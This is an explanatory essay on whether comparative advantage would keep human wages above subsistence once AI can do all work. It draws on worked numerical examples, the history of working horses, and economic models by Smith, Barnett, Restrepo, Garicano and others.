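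Suppose customers want 100 massages, and 20 machine-hours and 100 hours of human labour are available. If machines give the massages, they spend ten hours on them and write 1,000 reports in the other ten, while people write 100 more. If people give the massages, the machines can spend all 20 hours on reports and write 2,000. Customers get the same number of massages and 900 more reports.

The same numbers limit what people can earn. An hour of human massage replaces a tenth of a machine-hour. If a machine rents for $20 an hour, a customer can get the same massage from a machine for $2, so a person can't charge more than $2 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, the limit falls to 10 cents. Someone who found no massage customers could write reports instead, and an hour of that work would save a hundredth of a machine-hour. Pay therefore lies between a hundredth and a tenth of the machine's rent,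 depending on how many people compete for the massage work.

The economist Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gives the general rule. Employers use people for a task when

*w*/*L* < *c*/*A*,

where *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of computing, and *L* and *A* are how much of the task a person and an AI system get done. If AI becomes twice as productive at everything, the right-hand side halves, and people keep their work only if wages fall relative to the cost of computing. Hendrickson expects wages to adjust in this way, and he expects a richer economy to invent new tasks as well. But he grants that a comparative advantage would be little comfort to people living at subsistence.

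### What the pay would buy

Prices fall along with wages, so ten cents an hour buys more than it seems to. When the machine rents for $1, a report costs one cent and a massage ten, so an hour's pay buys ten reports or one massage. When the machine rents for $20, an hour's pay is $2 and buys the same amount. Before there were machines, an hour's work was worth only one report. Workers in this small economy are better off than they were without machines, however little they earn in dollars.

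That result depends on labour and machine time being the only costs, but bread also needs land. Suppose a loaf takes one cent of machine time (a hundredth of an hour) and four cents of land use. An hour's pay of ten cents then buys two loaves. If the owners of data centres and solar farms bid up the price of land until the land for each loaf costs 49 cents, a loaf costs 50 cents and takes five hours to earn. Low wages do no harm if the prices of the things people need fall at the same rate, but they are disastrous if food or housing prices don't fall as fast.

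### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

The best-known argument that wages could stay high is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post by the economics blogger Noah Smith, who republished it with clarifications in 2026. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but argues that most people might still have good jobs, many of them much like those of 2024.

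In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value when used for an hour of a doctor's work, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. Using it to see the patient would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it. He adds that if AI made society extremely rich, customers might readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

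Many readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone forever. In the 2026 version, he says he claimed only that this was possible, and that a limit on AI that does not apply to people is one way it could happen. He names two such limits, a shortage of computing power and restrictions on how much energy and land data centres can use. He now says the post advocated some legal limit on that energy and land use, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

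Other readers objected that computing will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replies that it will matter however much computing there is, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, and diverting it from them costs more and more. He is right about who would do which task, since people have the comparative advantage in massage whether the machine rents for $20 or $1. But comparative advantage does not keep the rent high. The AI in his example should avoid seeing patients only while another hour of engineering is worth more than $1,000. As more machines take up engineering, they will finish the most valuable projects, and the next hour may be worth $900. And if a machine-hour costs $1 to provide, investors will keep building machines until the rent falls to about $1. Wages will stay high only if computing is hard to expand as well as finite.

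The fall in the cost of computing may be slowing. Smith cites Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI has become cheaper much faster. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, but argues that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are one atom wide. That figure compares two lengths, and a chip has both length and width, so the remaining room could be much greater. Better software can also lower the cost of AI on existing chips.

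### Machines that multiply

A scarce human skill pays well partly because nobody can quickly produce more people who have it. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, point out that an AI's expertise isn't scarce in this way, because anyone with enough computing power can copy it. In their model, teams of people can still outperform AI that is more capable than the average person, because people with different strengths make up for each other's weaknesses and may coordinate better than machines. If people do coordinate better, though, machines are not yet better at everything.

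Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, asks what happens when AI workers multiply and land does not. By AGI he means technology that can replace human workers in all tasks. He writes total output as

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *L* is labour, including AI workers, *K* is equipment and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. If labour and equipment both double while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of 2⁻ᶜ. With *c* at 0.1, for example, each doubling lowers wages by about 7 per cent, and ten doublings cut them in half.

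Better technology can offset the fall in wages, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI arrives. He doesn't expect this to last forever, because productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding AI workers will lower wages. Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger limited how far wages could fall, because the number of workers shrank when people could not feed themselves. AI workers need electricity but no food, so wages could keep falling below what people need to survive. In 2025 Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125.

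Those odds are personal judgments, but the mechanism is sound. Smith accepts it, warning that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this if chip shortages do not. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his original post, objects that this defence is political and no longer economic.

The same reply raises a smaller problem. Even where land is cheap, people could lose their jobs if they use more of the other things a job requires than machines do. Suppose a massage needs a room that rents for $3 an hour, and the machine still rents for $20 an hour. The machine finishes in six minutes, so its massage costs $2.30, including 30 cents for the room. A person needs the room for a full hour, which costs $3, so nobody would hire her even if she worked for free. She would have to find work that needs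 no room, or use a room that nobody else wants.

### What happened to the horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of workers to the recent fate of horses. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, covers that history in more detail. For a long time new technology gave horses more to do. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. Railways put most of the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester out of business within three years. But goods and passengers still had to get to the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

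Engines that could do nearly all of a horse's work replaced most horses in the United States. A tractor maker's 1915 sales booklet said that some horses would "always have to be kept" for light jobs. By 1960 the number of horses in the country had fallen 85 per cent from its peak.

The essay uses an example to explain why comparative advantage did not save horses. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. When the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns its owner $1 a day. If its food, stabling and care cost $1.50 a day, the farmer is better off without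 it.

The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which should have helped horses. In the comments, the essay's author suggests that this was not enough because shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper in the same way. The massage worker has a similar problem, being able to afford any number of reports but not a loaf of bread.

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *What about the horses*, gives three reasons why people should do better than horses did. The first is that engines were better than horses by about the same margin at every task, whereas AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only a little ahead at others. This lets people specialise, but it does not guarantee that they can earn a living. In the example, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, and it still replaces the horse. Tabarrok acknowledges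 that the goods people make could become so abundant that their prices fall faster than people's output rises.

He also argues that people can use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. Better tools would raise human output, but if machines are also better at using them, a person's pay still can't exceed the cost of having a machine do the same work.

Tabarrok's third reason is that people own the machines and will spend much of the profit on services that other people provide. Owners would do well, and some would want human waiters and teachers, but people who own no machines would depend on that demand. One commenter adds that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. People still have a large advantage over horses, however productive they are, because they can vote themselves a pension.

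### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages in the long run if machines could do all work. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work, including physical work done through machines, with some finite amount of computing. That amount may be so large that using a person makes more sense. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

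Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must either increase or become extremely valuable for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are producing energy, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. *Supplementary work* is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

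Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Even if people specialised in one kind, as a country might specialise in one export, a fixed number of people could produce only a fixed amount, while machines produced ever more of everything else. If massages were essential to the economy, 100 people could never supply enough of them to go with billions of reports, so machines would give massages too, though people could keep working alongside them. Only supplementary work might be left entirely to people.

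A worker is then worth the computing that she saves. Her wage is

*W* = *A* × *C*,

where *C* is the computing needed to reproduce the most computationally demanding work she can do, and *A* is the output that one more unit of computing would produce. This is the same limit as in the massage example, where a person's hour was worth a tenth of the machine's. People in supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this. If they earned more, employers would automate the work.

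Total output is the sum of what computing and workers contribute. Suppose 100 workers each save 10 units of computing, and each unit of computing produces one unit of output.

| Units of computing | Total output | Pay per worker | Workers' share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1% |

Pay stays the same while the economy grows fiftyfold, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would come to about 10²⁸ at most. (A Fortune report, Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains. Its headline is also too strong, since Restrepo says only that much of today's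 work may never be automated.)

Workers' pay can rise while their share of income falls, if total income grows enough. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. But their data come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work, and in Restrepo's model pay eventually stops growing.

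Restrepo also proves that average wages would be higher than in an economy without AGI. If some workers moved to a zone where nobody used AI and produced goods as people did before, they would earn at least their old wages. A competitive economy already puts workers where they produce the most, so if they stay outside the zone, they must on average be worth at least as much outside it as inside. The massage worker is in the same position. She could write one report an hour without the machines, but she gives a massage and buys ten reports instead.

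The paper's title refers to what would be lost if people stopped working. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that hardly anyone would notice if they did so after AGI.

### Whether workers would really gain

The proof compares averages, so some people could still lose a great deal. A surgeon may earn a high wage because her skill is scarce. When machines learn the last task that only surgeons could do, her wage drops to the cost of the computing that replaces her. Restrepo finds that this drop is sudden if a lack of know-how was holding back automation, but that wages adjust gradually if the obstacle was a shortage of computing.

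Restrepo's proof does not compare future wages with today's, because its economy before AGI has no computing. Thompson and colleagues make this one of their main criticisms, since people now earn more than they would without computers, and the move from partial to full automation could take away some of that gain. They cite earlier research finding that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would still receive what they add to output if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

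They also object that Restrepo assumes doubling labour and computing doubles output, when an economy that also needs rare minerals might run short of them. His proof has the same weakness, because workers in the AI-free zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but says that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. That total could rise even if wages fell, however, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

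Thompson and colleagues also question how soon computing would be abundant enough for any of this to happen. In 2025 they cited a best AI score of 16 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as one sign that matching people might take vastly more computing, but later AI systems scored far higher. They are still right that being able to automate a task is not enough if the computing costs more than the worker.

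Computing could also become so plentiful that people's time is worth nothing, as Garicano (2025) shows in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. In his model, people earn money by saving computing, so their work has value as long as computing has a price. Suppose an AI system's attempt at a problem is worth 80 cents on average, and it costs 50 cents to turn a customer's vague need into a problem the system can attempt. Firms will keep preparing problems until they have used up the spare computing, which then earns 30 cents per problem. If preparation costs 80 cents or more, they stop. Once there are more machines than problems, some machines stand idle, and a person who does a machine's job saves nothing. In the massage example, the rent and the maximum wage would both be zero.

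Garicano concludes that people would become redundant only if AI could work without them, there was more computing power than problems to use it on, and new problems were expensive to prepare. In his model, the people who keep their jobs are those who know more than the AI, and there would be no such people if machines were better at everything.

Susskind calls the work that comparative advantage leaves for people a "general equilibrium limit" on automation. He imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is secretly the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because it would take time away from football. Likewise, it would be wasteful to leave people idle just because machines were better at everything. But Susskind stresses that this argument doesn't show how much the knitters would earn. In some of his own models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks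 and wages fall to zero. He knows of no economic law that guarantees enough demand for the remaining tasks to give everyone a living.

Many people already earn too little to live well. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet, even though comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

### Comparative advantage and being best

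Writers who want to reassure workers often start from comparative advantage and conclude that people will remain best at something. Econlib's article begins by correctly illustrating the principle with a weaver's apprentice in nineteenth-century Lancashire, who winds bobbins because his time is worth less than the master's, although the master could wind them faster. But it ends by telling workers to concentrate on judgment, physical presence and creative improvisation, where human intuition supposedly "remains the most efficient input". The apprentice's story gives no reason to expect people to be good at those things in particular, because he was given the winding despite being worse at it than the master.

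The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that it is nonsensical to think machines will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. They are right that machines cannot have a comparative advantage in everything. If a machine gives up fewer reports than a person does for each massage it gives, it gives up more massages for each report it writes, so the person has the comparative advantage in writing reports. But machines can have an absolute advantage in everything, which only means that they are better than people at every task.

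A person's comparative advantage can change even if her skills stay the same. Suppose engineers improve the machine so that it gives 200 massages an hour instead of 10 but still writes 100 reports. The machine could now write half a report in the time it takes to give a massage, and she could write a whole one, so her comparative advantage is now in writing reports. If the machine still rents for $20, the most she can earn falls from $2 to 20 cents.

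Smith doesn't confuse comparative advantage with being best, but he says that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something, and there is an exception. If the machine could write ten reports or give ten massages an hour, and a person could write one report or give one massage, both would give up one report for each massage. Neither would have a comparative advantage in anything. The person could still find work at either job for up to a tenth of the machine's rent.
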